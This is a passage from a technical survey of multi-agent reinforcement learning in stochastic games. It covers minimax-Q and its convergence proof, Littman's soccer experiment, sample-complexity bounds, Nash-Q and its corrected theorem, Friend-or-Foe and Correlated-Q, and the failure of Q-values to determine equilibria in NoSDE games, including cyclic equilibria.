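Each constraint requires the policy to earn at least v against one of the opponent's actions. Suppose the table for the one-state game holds only the immediate rewards, and let p be the probability of Up. The constraints are 4p − 1 ≥ v for Left and 1 − 2p ≥ v for Right. The largest v that satisfies both is 1/3, at p = 1/3. If the players choose Up and Left, player 1 receives 3 and the sample is 3 + ½ × ⅓ = 3.167. With α = 1/2, the entry moves from 3 to 3.083. Solving the program again gives p = 0.329 and v = 0.342.

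The minimax-Q learner has to see the opponent's action, because that action determines which Q-table entry to update. It doesn't need to see the opponent's rewards, which are the negatives of its own. Later algorithms for zero-sum games don't need to see the opponent's actions either.

Poupart's lecture slides *Multiagent RL* (2026) give the new value as the maximum over the learner's actions of the minimum over the opponent's actions. If the learner cannot randomize, this formula is correct when the players take turns, as in chess, and needs no linear program, but it can be badly wrong when they move simultaneously. In the one-state game with only the immediate rewards, it gives −1 instead of 1/3.

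### Why minimax-Q converges

Littman had no convergence proof for minimax-Q in 1994. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that it "sure seemed like it should" converge, and that Csaba Szepesvári later helped him find the right conditions. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) proved convergence as a case of a general theorem. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) also applied the theorem to several other learning rules.

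The difficulty is that each sample is noisy and also contains V(s′), which the learner is still estimating. If the learner knew the true values V\*, the samples r + γV\*(s′) for an entry would average to the correct Q-value, and classical stochastic approximation theory would guarantee convergence. The theorem gives conditions under which the learner still converges when it uses its own estimates instead.

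Let G be the fraction of an entry's old error that remains after an update, and let F be the largest fraction of the table's current error that the update can add through V(s′). Minimax-Q has G = 1 − α and F = γα for the entry it updates, and G = 1 and F = 0 for every other entry. The theorem requires the product of the G's for each entry to tend to zero, so that the effect of the initial values vanishes. It also requires F ≤ γ(1 − G) for some γ below 1, so that the fraction of error an update adds is at most γ times the fraction it removes. The second condition holds with equality, and the first holds if the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum.

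F equals γα because val never changes by more than the largest change in the payoffs, which is also why Shapley's operator is a contraction. Maxima, minima and fixed weighted averages have this property too, but Boltzmann averages, which weight each action by an exponential function of its Q-value, do not. The proof therefore doesn't cover a learner that replaces val with a Boltzmann average.

Minimax-Q's table therefore converges with probability 1 to the equilibrium Q-values under the same step-size conditions as ordinary Q-learning, as long as the players keep trying every joint action in every state. The target stays the same even if the opponent is learning or playing badly, whereas in the token game player 1's correct Q-values changed whenever player 2's policy did.

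The learner can explore its own actions but cannot make the opponent explore, so the opponent still affects what the learner sees. Littman concedes in the retrospective that an uncooperative opponent may confine play to a small part of the game, leaving the learner with a very poor policy elsewhere.

Accurate values also give a good policy here, which was not true for a learner that picks the larger Q-value in the token game. If V is within ε of the true value in every state, a player who solves the stage games at V and always plays the resulting mixed strategies guarantees itself a payoff within 2γε/(1 − γ) of the game's value. The bound is 2ε at a discount factor of 1/2 and 18ε at 0.9. It can be very loose. In the one-state game, it allows the policy from the first sweep to lose 0.912, but the actual loss is 0.056.

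### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simplified game of soccer. Two players stand on different squares of a 4 × 5 grid, and one has the ball. In each round, both choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game carries out the moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player ends up with the ball. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point and resets the board. The discount factor is 0.9. The game has at most 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states, each with 25 pairs of actions, so the table has at most 19,000 entries.

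An attacker facing a defender head-on has to randomise, because a defender who knows which way the attacker will go can block it forever. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, using minimax-Q and ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent's actions. Each algorithm trained once against a random opponent and once against another learner of the same kind. He then froze the policies and tested each one against a random player, a hand-written policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained to beat that frozen policy.

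| Policy | Won against random | Won against hand-written | Won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learner trained against itself had the best results against the first two opponents but never scored against its challenger in 1,200 games. Littman found that it had happened to learn a perfect defence against the hand-written policy. Success against a few fixed opponents is therefore weak evidence of low exploitability. Results against the challengers measure exploitability more directly, but they give only a lower bound, since a better-trained challenger might have won more.

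Neither minimax-Q policy had reached equilibrium, where each would have won half its games. Littman described the better one as beatable "but only barely so", which seems to understate its weakness, since it lost five games out of eight. The million training steps averaged about 53 per table entry and were spread unevenly. His step sizes did not meet the conditions of the later theorem either, because their sum was finite. He multiplied α by 0.9999954 after every step, so it fell from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and the step sizes would add up to only about 217,000 even if the run never ended.

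### Why minimax-Q cannot exploit a weak opponent

Minimax-Q uses the opponent's observed action only to decide which entry to update. When it computes V, it assumes the worst column, however rarely the opponent has played it. In the one-state game, suppose player 2 always plays Left. Player 1's best response is always to play Up, which earns 3 in every round and is worth 6. The minimax policy plays Up with probability 0.307 and earns 0.456, the same as against a perfect opponent, no matter how long player 1 observes player 2. In Bowling and Veloso's terms, minimax-Q converges but is not rational.

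A minimax policy can still gain from an opponent's mistakes that it happens to exploit, and in soccer both minimax-Q policies beat the random player 99.3% of the time. But they took longer to win than the Q-learner trained against the random player, which completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps, compared with 6,500 for the minimax-Q policy trained against the same opponent. This matters because discounting makes an early goal worth more than a late one.

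Critics asked Littman why he had frozen the policies, since an agent that keeps learning could adapt to a weak opponent. He had anticipated part of this criticism in 1994, when he warned that a devious opponent could lead an adaptive agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. In the retrospective he accepts that the split between training and testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit.

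### How much data a learner needs

The 1996 theorem describes what happens after infinitely many visits, whereas R-Max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, has a guarantee for finite play. It builds a model of the game from experience and assigns the largest possible reward to unfamiliar states, which leads it to explore them. It plays near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps, and Littman considers its guarantees much better than those for minimax-Q.

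Recent work studies sample complexity, the number of observed transitions a learner needs to find an ε-approximate equilibrium. Most of this work uses a fixed number of rounds, the horizon H, instead of discounting. Let S be the number of states, and A and B the numbers of actions of the two players. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward in a game is at most H. The bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors.

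The simplest approach assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action. The learner samples every combination equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and computes an equilibrium of the estimated game with Shapley's method. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that about H³/ε² samples per combination are enough. Because the transition probabilities may differ from round to round, there are SABH combinations of state, joint action and round, and the total is about SABH⁴/ε² samples.

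The number of samples need not grow with the product AB. Q-FTRL, an algorithm that Gen Li and three co-authors published in 2022, needs about S(A + B)H⁴/ε² samples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Each player estimates the payoffs of its own actions against the other's current policy and favours actions that have done well so far, with a penalty that keeps its policy random. This lets the learner concentrate its samples on the action pairs that matter.

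Without a simulator, the learner sees only the states that play reaches. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the algorithms for this case and introduces ME-Nash-QL, a descendant of minimax-Q that keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every Q-value. A bonus for rarely tried joint actions widens the gap between the estimates and makes both players explore, so the algorithm itself produces the visits that the 1996 theorem had to assume.

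The last column of the table applies the formulas to a game the size of Littman's soccer, with S = 760, A = B = 5 and ε = 1. H is 10 because a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten rounds on average.

| Algorithm | Source of data | Samples | Soccer-sized game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, then solve | simulator | SABH⁴/ε² | 190 million |
| Q-FTRL | simulator | S(A + B)H⁴/ε² | 76 million |
| V-learning | play | S(A + B)H⁶/ε² | 7.6 billion |
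| Nash-VI | play | SABH⁴/ε² | 190 million |
| ME-Nash-QL | play | SABH⁴/ε² | 190 million |

Learning from play needs at least SAH⁴/ε² samples even when player 2 has only one action, so Nash-VI and ME-Nash-QL depend optimally on S, H and ε. The remaining gap is between the factor AB in their bounds and A + B in the lower bound. V-learning replaces AB with A + B, but its bound has an extra factor of H², and its output is a mixture of policies that depends on the history. ME-Nash-QL returns a single policy for each player that depends only on the state and the round. It stores no more than the Q-table, while Nash-VI also stores estimates of the transition probabilities.

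These bounds apply only after an initial number of samples, called the burn-in. The burn-in is S³ABH⁴ for Nash-VI and SABH¹⁰ for ME-Nash-QL, so ME-Nash-QL has the smaller one when S is larger than H³. Both exceed 100 trillion for the soccer-sized game, so the figure of 190 million describes how the bounds scale and is not a usable estimate. The bounds also cover the hardest game of a given size, whereas Littman's learners were already hard to beat after a million steps.

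*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible games, periodically draws a game from it, and plays an equilibrium of that game. This does not require that the players can always get from one state to another. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) presents a variant of minimax-Q for neural networks, which are needed when a game has too many states to store in a table. Its sample bound is also of order 1/ε², but does not grow with the number of states or actions.

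## Nash-Q and its variants for games with mixed interests

Minimax-Q works because every equilibrium of a zero-sum stage game has the same value. When the players' interests are mixed, a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a learner can no longer infer the others' payoffs from its own. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended minimax-Q to such games by replacing the minimax value with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm became known as Nash-Q. Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003) gave a corrected convergence theorem and reported two experiments.

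### The algorithm

Nash-Q assumes that each agent sees every player's action and reward. The agent keeps one Q-table for each player, including itself, with an entry for every state and joint action. Each round has five steps:

1. In state s, the agent chooses an action, sometimes at random so that it explores.
2. It observes the joint action a, the rewards r₁, …, rₙ and the next state s′.
3. It takes the stage game whose payoffs are its current estimates Q₁(s′, ·), …, Qₙ(s′, ·) and computes a Nash equilibrium π₁, …, πₙ of that game.
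4. It works out what each player i would earn there: NashQᵢ(s′) = Σₐ′ π₁(a′₁) ⋯ πₙ(a′ₙ) Qᵢ(s′, a′).
5. It updates one entry in every player's table:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ NashQᵢ(s′) ]

Suppose an entry is 0, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 1/2, and the estimates at the next state form the stag hunt. If the agent computes the stag equilibrium, the sample is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the entry rises to 2.3. If it computes the hare equilibrium, the sample is 3.7 and the entry rises to 1.85.

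Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*, point out that players who observe the same things hold identical estimates. In Nash-Q, the estimates match only if the players also use the same initial Q-tables, step sizes and choices of equilibrium. A player that meets these conditions in effect runs its own copy of the other players' learning.

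With n players, S states and A actions per player, each agent stores n × S × Aⁿ numbers. For two players in Littman's soccer game, that is at most 38,000. With ten players, the same 760 states and five actions per player, each agent would store 74 billion, and in practice the number of states would grow too.

Step 3 also takes a lot of computation. Minimax-Q solves a linear program at each step, but no fast general algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium when interests are mixed, even with two players. The usual choice for two players is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which moves between candidate strategies until it reaches an equilibrium and can take exponentially many steps. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, note that running it at every step can be slow, and that it may stop with an error in games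 with certain ties. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational even when every payoff is a whole number, so the agent may have to use an approximation.

### Bowling's counterexample

Hu and Wellman (1998) tried to prove that the Nash-Q update is a contraction, like Shapley's operator. Their proof requires that a small change in the Q-values never change the equilibrium payoffs by a larger amount. General stage games lack this property. In the stag hunt, a player's equilibrium payoff can fall from 4 to 3 when play switches to another equilibrium, even though the Q-values stay the same.

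Hu and Wellman therefore restricted the stage games to those with one of two special kinds of equilibrium:

- **Global optimum:** every player receives the highest payoff it could get from any joint action.
- **Saddle point:** no player would be worse off if the others deviated. As in any Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating itself.

A team game always has a global optimum, and a two-player zero-sum game always has a saddle point. The 1998 theorem allowed each stage game to have either kind. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is not enough. In his counterexample, one state leads to a second state, where the players choose actions, collect their rewards and stop. Here are the payoffs in the second state, with his small number ε set to 0.1:

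| Joint action | True Q-values | Estimated Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Up, Right | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Down, Left | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Down, Right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

With the true values, player 1 prefers Down and player 2 prefers Right whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives each player 0.9. It is a saddle point, because each player would get 1.1 if the other deviated. With the estimated values, player 1 always prefers Up and player 2 always prefers Left, and the only equilibrium is a global optimum that gives each player 1.1. No estimate is off by more than 0.1, but the equilibrium payoff is off by 0.2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the update passes an error of 0.18 back to the first state. The largest error has grown from 0.1 to 0.18, so the update is not a contraction.

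The counterexample refutes the lemma behind the proof, but Nash-Q would still succeed in this game. The second state's rewards don't depend on any later estimate, so the learner eventually estimates them correctly and then corrects its estimates for the first state.

### The corrected theorem

Bowling's repair requires that the stage games met during learning and those defined by the true Q-values all have a global optimum, or that they all have a saddle point. The learner must also use that kind of equilibrium in its updates, because a stage game can have both. In the stag hunt, for example, both players hunting stag is a global optimum, and both hunting hare is a saddle point, since a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does.

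The proof shows that under this condition the equilibrium payoffs change no more than the Q-values do. Suppose corresponding entries of two sets of Q-values differ by at most δ. If both stage games have a global optimum, each player's equilibrium payoff in each game is the largest entry in that player's table, and these largest entries also differ by at most δ.

The saddle-point case takes a little more work. Let (x, y) be a saddle point of the first stage game and (x′, y′) a saddle point of the second, and let u and u′ be player 1's payoffs in the two games. Then

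u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u′(x′, y) − δ ≥ u′(x′, y′) − δ

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y, and the second because the tables are close. The third holds because player 1 is no worse off when player 2 deviates from y′ to y. Swapping the two games gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs differ by at most δ. If the second game had a global optimum instead, the third inequality could fail, because player 1 might lose a lot when player 2 deviates.

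The rest of the proof is much like the one for minimax-Q. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the tables converge to Nash Q-values if the players try every joint action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes meet the usual conditions.

### How demanding the condition is

Zero-sum and team games satisfy the condition if the learners start with suitable tables. In a zero-sum game, tables that start as each other's negatives stay that way, so every stage game has a saddle point. In a team game, tables that start identical stay identical, so the largest entry in each stage game is a global optimum.

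Outside these two classes, the condition often fails immediately. In the token game, suppose all estimates of future value start at zero. In state 1, keeping the token gives players 1 and 2 rewards of 1 and 0, and sending it gives them 0 and 3. Player 1 keeps it, and player 2 would be better off if player 1 sent it, so this equilibrium is a saddle point but not a global optimum. In state 2, keeping the token gives them 3 and 1, and sending it gives both players 0, so keeping it is a global optimum but not a saddle point. Both kinds of equilibrium occur from the first sweep, and value iteration never approaches the equilibrium values in this game.

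Bowling concluded that the theorem gives no real guarantee in practice. Q-tables that satisfy the condition may stop satisfying it after the next update, and the kind of equilibrium must match that of the true Q-values, which the learner doesn't know. Shoham and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a game would meet the condition throughout learning, and found it hard to think of natural examples of such games other than zero-sum and team games.

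Later work has mostly kept the condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) uses Nash-Q for games between large coalitions, and omits the convergence proof because it is essentially Hu and Wellman's. *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) studies how much data Nash-Q needs when a weighted sum of features replaces the table of Q-values, and it uses the same two kinds of equilibrium.

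### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested whether Nash-Q needs the condition in practice. In both games, two players start in the bottom corners of a 3 × 3 grid and simultaneously move one square up, down, left or right. If they try to enter the same non-goal square, they bounce back and lose 1 each. A player who reaches its goal earns 100, and the game ends as soon as either player does. The discount factor is 0.99.

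In the first game, each player's goal is the opposite top corner, four moves away. Many pairs of routes let both players arrive together without colliding, and each pair is worth 100 × 0.99³ = 97.0 to each player, so the game has several equilibria but only one equilibrium Q-function.

In the second game, both players want to reach the middle square of the top row, and each earns 100 if they arrive together. A move up from a bottom corner succeeds only half the time. The reliable route goes through the bottom middle square, which only one player can enter at a time. If player 1 takes it while player 2 tries to move up, player 1 is certain to arrive in three moves, which is worth 98.0. Player 2 arrives at the same time only if its first move succeeds, so its value is 49.0.

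A second equilibrium reverses the roles. In a third, both players randomise, trying for the middle square 97% of the time, and each has an expected return of only 49.4. The three equilibria have different Q-functions.

Here are the Q-values at the starting position in the equilibrium where player 1 takes the middle square, leaving out moves into walls:

| | Player 2 moves to the middle | Player 2 moves up |
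|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 moves to the middle** | 96.0, 47.5 | 98.0, 49.0 |
| **Player 1 moves up** | 49.0, 98.0 | 73.3, 61.1 |

The equilibrium is the top right cell. It isn't a global optimum, because player 2 could get 98.0 elsewhere, and it isn't a saddle point, because player 1 would lose 2 if player 2 also tried to move to the middle. The second game therefore violates the theorem's condition even with exact Q-values.

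In both grid games, stage games that arose during learning violated the condition. Nash-Q still converged consistently in the first game, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the second, it sometimes failed, and Zehfroosh and Tanner report a 79% success rate. With three equilibria available, the players can compute different ones or switch between them from one update to the next, in which case the Q-tables have no single target.

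Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with single-agent Q-learning, in which each player ignores the other's actions. The players learned first, then played using what they had learned. Pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely to follow a joint optimal path, in which the two routes fit together and neither player could do better. Both players also did better when only one of them used Nash-Q than when neither did. A version that balanced exploration with exploitation while learning improved performance further. These encouraging results come from games with only two players and at most 72 arrangements of the players on the grid, where solving a stage game at every step takes little computation.

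Zehfroosh and Tanner's variant, delayed Nash-Q, converged every time on the same two games. It starts every estimate at the highest possible value, which encourages exploration, and changes an estimate only after the players have tried the corresponding joint action a set number of times. In all but a limited number of rounds, each player's value is guaranteed to be at most slightly below its equilibrium value, but this guarantee still requires Hu and Wellman's condition.

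### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, separated the two cases of the theorem into two algorithms. Someone tells the learner in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe. With a friend, the learner runs Friend-Q, which values a state at the largest entry in the learner's own table there:

V₁(s) = max over a and b of Q₁(s, a, b)

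A learner using Friend-Q assumes that the other player will help it reach its best outcome. A learner facing a foe uses Foe-Q, which is minimax-Q applied to the learner's own rewards. Neither algorithm requires the learner to observe the other player's rewards or compute a Nash equilibrium.

Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge in any game because neither a maximum nor a minimax value can change by more than the largest change in the payoffs. The learner never has to check the intermediate stage games. It converges to an equilibrium only if the friend or foe label suits the game. In the stag hunt, Friend-Q gives the game a value of 4 and Foe-Q gives it a value of 3, and each value matches the payoff at one of the equilibria.

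A wrong label can lead to large losses. In the second grid game, two Friend-Q learners would each expect 98.0 from moving to the middle, assuming the other will move up. They would collide in every round and each lose 1 per round forever, for a discounted total of −100. Even the equilibrium in which both randomise is worth 49.4 to each.

Friend-Q can also fail when all players share the same payoffs. In the fruit-naming game, both players correctly learn that a match is worth 1, but not which fruit to name. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, addressed this with optimal adaptive learning, the first algorithm proved to converge to an optimal equilibrium in any team game. The players learn the game while learning to coordinate in it. Each player treats joint actions with estimated values close enough to the best as equally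 good, and chooses among them by responding to a sample of the others' recent actions. Randomness in the samples eventually breaks the tie, and the players then stick to the joint action they reached.

Friend-or-Foe Q-learning casts doubt on the need for Nash-Q's most computationally demanding step, calculating an equilibrium of each stage game. If every stage game has a global optimum, a player's equilibrium payoff is the largest entry in its payoff table, and if every one has a saddle point, it is the minimax value. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), which studies learners that can also consult outside advisors, proves convergence under the same kind of assumption for a learner that never computes an equilibrium. It concludes that the equilibrium calculation in Nash-Q is unnecessary. The calculation therefore matters mainly in games where the convergence theorem does not apply.

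### Correlated-Q

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's Correlated-Q, published in 2003, keeps Nash-Q's tables but updates them with the payoffs of a correlated equilibrium. This makes each stage game much easier to solve. The unknowns are the probabilities σ(a) of the joint actions, and for each player i and each pair of its actions c and d, they must satisfy

Σ_b σ(c, b) [ Qᵢ(c, b) − Qᵢ(d, b) ] ≥ 0

where b runs over the other players' actions. In words, a player told to play c must not gain by playing d instead. These constraints are linear in σ, so a linear program can find a solution. With two players and five actions each, the program has 25 unknowns and 40 such constraints. For a Nash equilibrium, σ would also have to be a product of separate probabilities for each player, and the problem would no longer be linear.

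A stage game usually has many correlated equilibria, so Greenwald and Hall proposed four rules for choosing one. The last column shows the result of each rule in the game of chicken, where each player gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1.

| Rule | What the chosen equilibrium maximises | Result in chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the players' payoffs | 4 in total, divided in any of several ways |
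| Egalitarian | The smallest payoff of any player | 2 each |
| Republican | The largest payoff of any player | 3 for one player, 1 for the other |
| Libertarian | Each player's own payoff, so each may pick a different equilibrium | Both dare and get 0 |

The first three rules give all players the same objective, so players who see the same Q-values can agree on an equilibrium. They may still need a shared way to break ties. In chicken, for example, the republican rule does not determine which player gets 3. The libertarian rule lets each player choose its favourite equilibrium and play its own part in it, so the original coordination problem returns. In the stag hunt, all four rules select stag.

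In Greenwald and Hall's experiments on several grid games, all four versions of Correlated-Q converged to equilibrium policies. Shoham and colleagues note that these were Nash equilibria without correlation, and that Greenwald and her co-authors gave no formal convergence results. Greenwald and Hall also ran a small zero-sum soccer game for a million steps. Correlated-Q learned the same values as Foe-Q, with randomised policies, whereas ordinary Q-learning did not converge. Friend-Q converged to a policy in which a player gives up the ball because it expects its opponent to score an own goal.

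Correlated-Q reduces the computation needed at each step, but every player must still see all players' rewards. Like all methods that learn from stage-game values, it is also limited because in some games these values do not determine an equilibrium policy, whatever selection rule the players use.

### Learning with less information

Nash-Q's requirements make it a poor model of how competitors learn. Rival firms, for example, can see one another's prices but usually not their profits. Ozdaglar and colleagues say that update rules that need coordination and heavy computation are better understood as ways to compute equilibria than as natural behaviour for self-interested players.

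Medhin and colleagues removed these requirements in two-player games. Each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward, and runs ordinary Q-learning on a table with one entry per state and own action. The player's policy may be random, but it must maximise the player's expected payoff according to that table.

Medhin and colleagues show that the policies are a Nash equilibrium of the full game if each player's table is correct given the other's policy and each player's policy is optimal for its own table.

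They also present a theorem that the tables always converge to such a solution, but its proof has a gap. They show that the squared changes in the Q-values have a finite sum and infer that the Q-values converge, which does not follow. For example, a number that grows by 1/t at each step t grows without limit, even though its squared changes have a finite sum.

Their simulations don't fill the gap either. In a randomly generated game with ten states, and five and seven actions for the two players, the learners reached an equilibrium after 4,000 iterations. But the second player's reward was 80% the first player's reward and 20% independent noise, so the players' interests largely coincided. The method solved four linear programs per iteration in this test and ran little faster than Nash-Q with Lemke–Howson. With neural networks in place of tables, its results in a grid game and in Leduc hold'em,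 a small version of poker, were comparable to those in earlier work.

*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) offers firmer guarantees for learners with minimal information. Its learners adjust their policies towards actions that have earned high rewards, without following gradients or knowing what kind of game they are in. The paper proves that they come close to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share the same rewards, with an error proportional to how often they explore. Nash-Q's condition holds naturally in the same two classes, but these learners do not need to see one another's rewards or compute a stage-game equilibrium at any step.

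## Why equilibrium values do not always reveal the equilibrium

Nash-Q can fail when a stage game has several equilibria, and solving each stage game can be slow. The keep-or-send token game avoids both problems. It has only one stationary equilibrium, and only the token holder makes a choice, so solving a stage game just means picking the larger of two numbers. Value iteration still fails on it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved the stronger result that even a learner with the exact equilibrium Q-values could not work out the equilibrium from them.

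### Two games with the same Q-values

At the equilibrium, where player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, the Q-values are:

| State and holder's action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

In both states, the holder's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4. Every mixture of the two actions is therefore an equilibrium of the stage game, so the Q-values give no reason to choose 5/12 over 9/10.

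Q-values are also tied at the equilibrium of matching pennies, but both players choose in the same stage game, so its payoff table is enough to find the mixture each player needs to keep the other indifferent. In the token game, player 2's mixture in state 2 has to keep player 1 indifferent in state 1. Finding that mixture requires knowing how much of player 1's Q-value for sending is immediate reward and how much is future value, and the Q-value gives only their sum.

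Suppose player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when player 2 keeps the token rises from 3 to 3.25. If player 2 sends with probability 1/2, player 1's value in state 2 is halfway between 3 and 7, which is 5. For player 1, sending is then worth 0.25 + ¾ × 5 = 4 and player 2 keeping the token is worth 3.25 + ¾ × 5 = 7, both as before. All eight Q-values are unchanged, but player 2's equilibrium probability of sending has risen from 5/12 to 1/2. The same Q-values are consistent with any equilibrium probability q strictly between 0 and 1, if player 1's reward is 3q − 1.25 for sending and 3q + 1.75 when player 2 keeps the token.

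Zinkevich and colleagues studied games with two players, two states and deterministic transitions, in which only one player chooses at a time, between at most two actions, and there is no deterministic stationary equilibrium. They call these NoSDE games, pronounced "nasty". They proved that for every NoSDE game there is another NoSDE game with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium.

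The theorem rules out any method that computes stationary equilibria of general-sum games from Q-values alone. This includes Nash-Q and every version of Correlated-Q, however much data they have. Zero-sum games are an exception because any equilibrium of the stage games at the true Q-values is an equilibrium of the whole game.

In a footnote, Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that a method might avoid the problem by storing state values as well as Q-values, although they knew of no algorithm that did so. This works in the token game, where player 1's value in state 2 is 3q + 7(1 − q), so a value of 16/3 implies q = 5/12 and a value of 5 implies q = 1/2. In general, policies that form an equilibrium of every stage game and reproduce every player's state values are a stationary equilibrium, because no player can gain from a single deviation. But the learner would still have to find the equilibrium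 values first.

### Value iteration goes in circles

Value iteration on the original token game starts with every value at zero. Each sweep computes the value to each holder of keeping and of sending the token, then picks the action with the higher value.

| Sweep | Player 1: keep or send | Player 1's choice | Player 2: keep or send | Player 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 or 0.00 | keep | 1.00 or 0.00 | keep |
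| 2 | 1.75 or 2.25 | send | 1.75 or 0.00 | keep |
| 3 | 2.69 or 3.94 | send | 2.31 or 2.81 | send |
| 4 | 3.95 or 1.27 | keep | 3.11 or 3.23 | send |
| 5 | 3.96 or 2.21 | keep | 3.43 or 2.43 | keep |
| 6 | 3.97 or 3.91 | keep | 3.57 or 1.82 | keep |
| 7 | 3.98 or 5.18 | send | 3.68 or 1.36 | keep |

From sweep 2 onwards, the choices repeat every five sweeps. This happens because a holder's choice depends only on the difference between its values in the two states, and these differences are the same after sweep 7 as after sweep 2. After both sweeps, player 1's value is 3 higher in state 2 than in state 1, and player 2's value is 2 higher in state 1 than in state 2.

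The rule for choosing among equilibria makes no difference here, because rules can only disagree when a holder's options are tied, and in this run they never are. The smallest gap is in sweep 6, where keeping is better for player 1 by 0.0625. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that no rule that plays an equilibrium of each stage game converges to the equilibrium values when started at zero.

They also proved that the utilitarian rule, which maximises the players' total payoff, fails in every NoSDE game from any starting values, including the exact equilibrium values. In the token game, sending gives the two players 10 in total and keeping gives them 8, so the rule breaks player 1's tie in favour of sending. Player 2's value in state 1 then rises from its equilibrium value of 16/3 to 6.

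Friend-or-Foe Q-learning converges, but not to an equilibrium. In the token game, both players always send if they treat each other as friends and always keep if they treat each other as foes. In either case, player 1 could do better by changing strategy alone.

### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed using the cycle as the solution. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players use in order, one per round, and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating alone, from any state and at any stage of the cycle. Unlike tit-for-tat, which reacts to what the other player did, a cyclic policy depends only on the state and the current stage of the cycle.

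One way to find a cyclic equilibrium is to run value iteration for many sweeps and look for an earlier table of values that closely matches the last one. If the match is k sweeps back, the last k policies form the cycle. The players use them in reverse order, because value iteration works backwards in time, so its latest policy is for the round with the most play still to come. If the two tables differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating.

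The token game gives a cycle of five stages. The numbers in brackets show what the other action would be worth.

| Stage | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep, worth 5.19 (5.13) | keep, worth 4.37 (2.62) |
| 2 | keep, worth 5.59 (3.84) | keep, worth 4.49 (3.49) |
| 3 | keep, worth 6.12 (3.43) | send, worth 4.66 (4.53) |
| 4 | send, worth 6.82 (5.57) | send, worth 4.71 (4.21) |
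| 5 | send, worth 6.10 (4.89) | keep, worth 4.28 (1.96) |

The choice is the better action at every stage, so this is an equilibrium in which neither player needs to randomise. Each holder gets more than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium. Player 2 eventually has the token for four rounds out of five, and player 1 returns it as soon as it arrives.

The players must agree on the current stage of the cycle, which can be hard when the cycle is long. In another example from Zinkevich and colleagues, each player can either end the game or pass the turn to the other. The cycle has 4 stages at a discount factor of 2/3, 8 at 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999.

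In 1997, *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* had already presented a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. This cannot happen in a finite discounted game, because Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium. The token game has both a stationary equilibrium and a cyclic one, and value iteration happens to find the cyclic one.

### Random games

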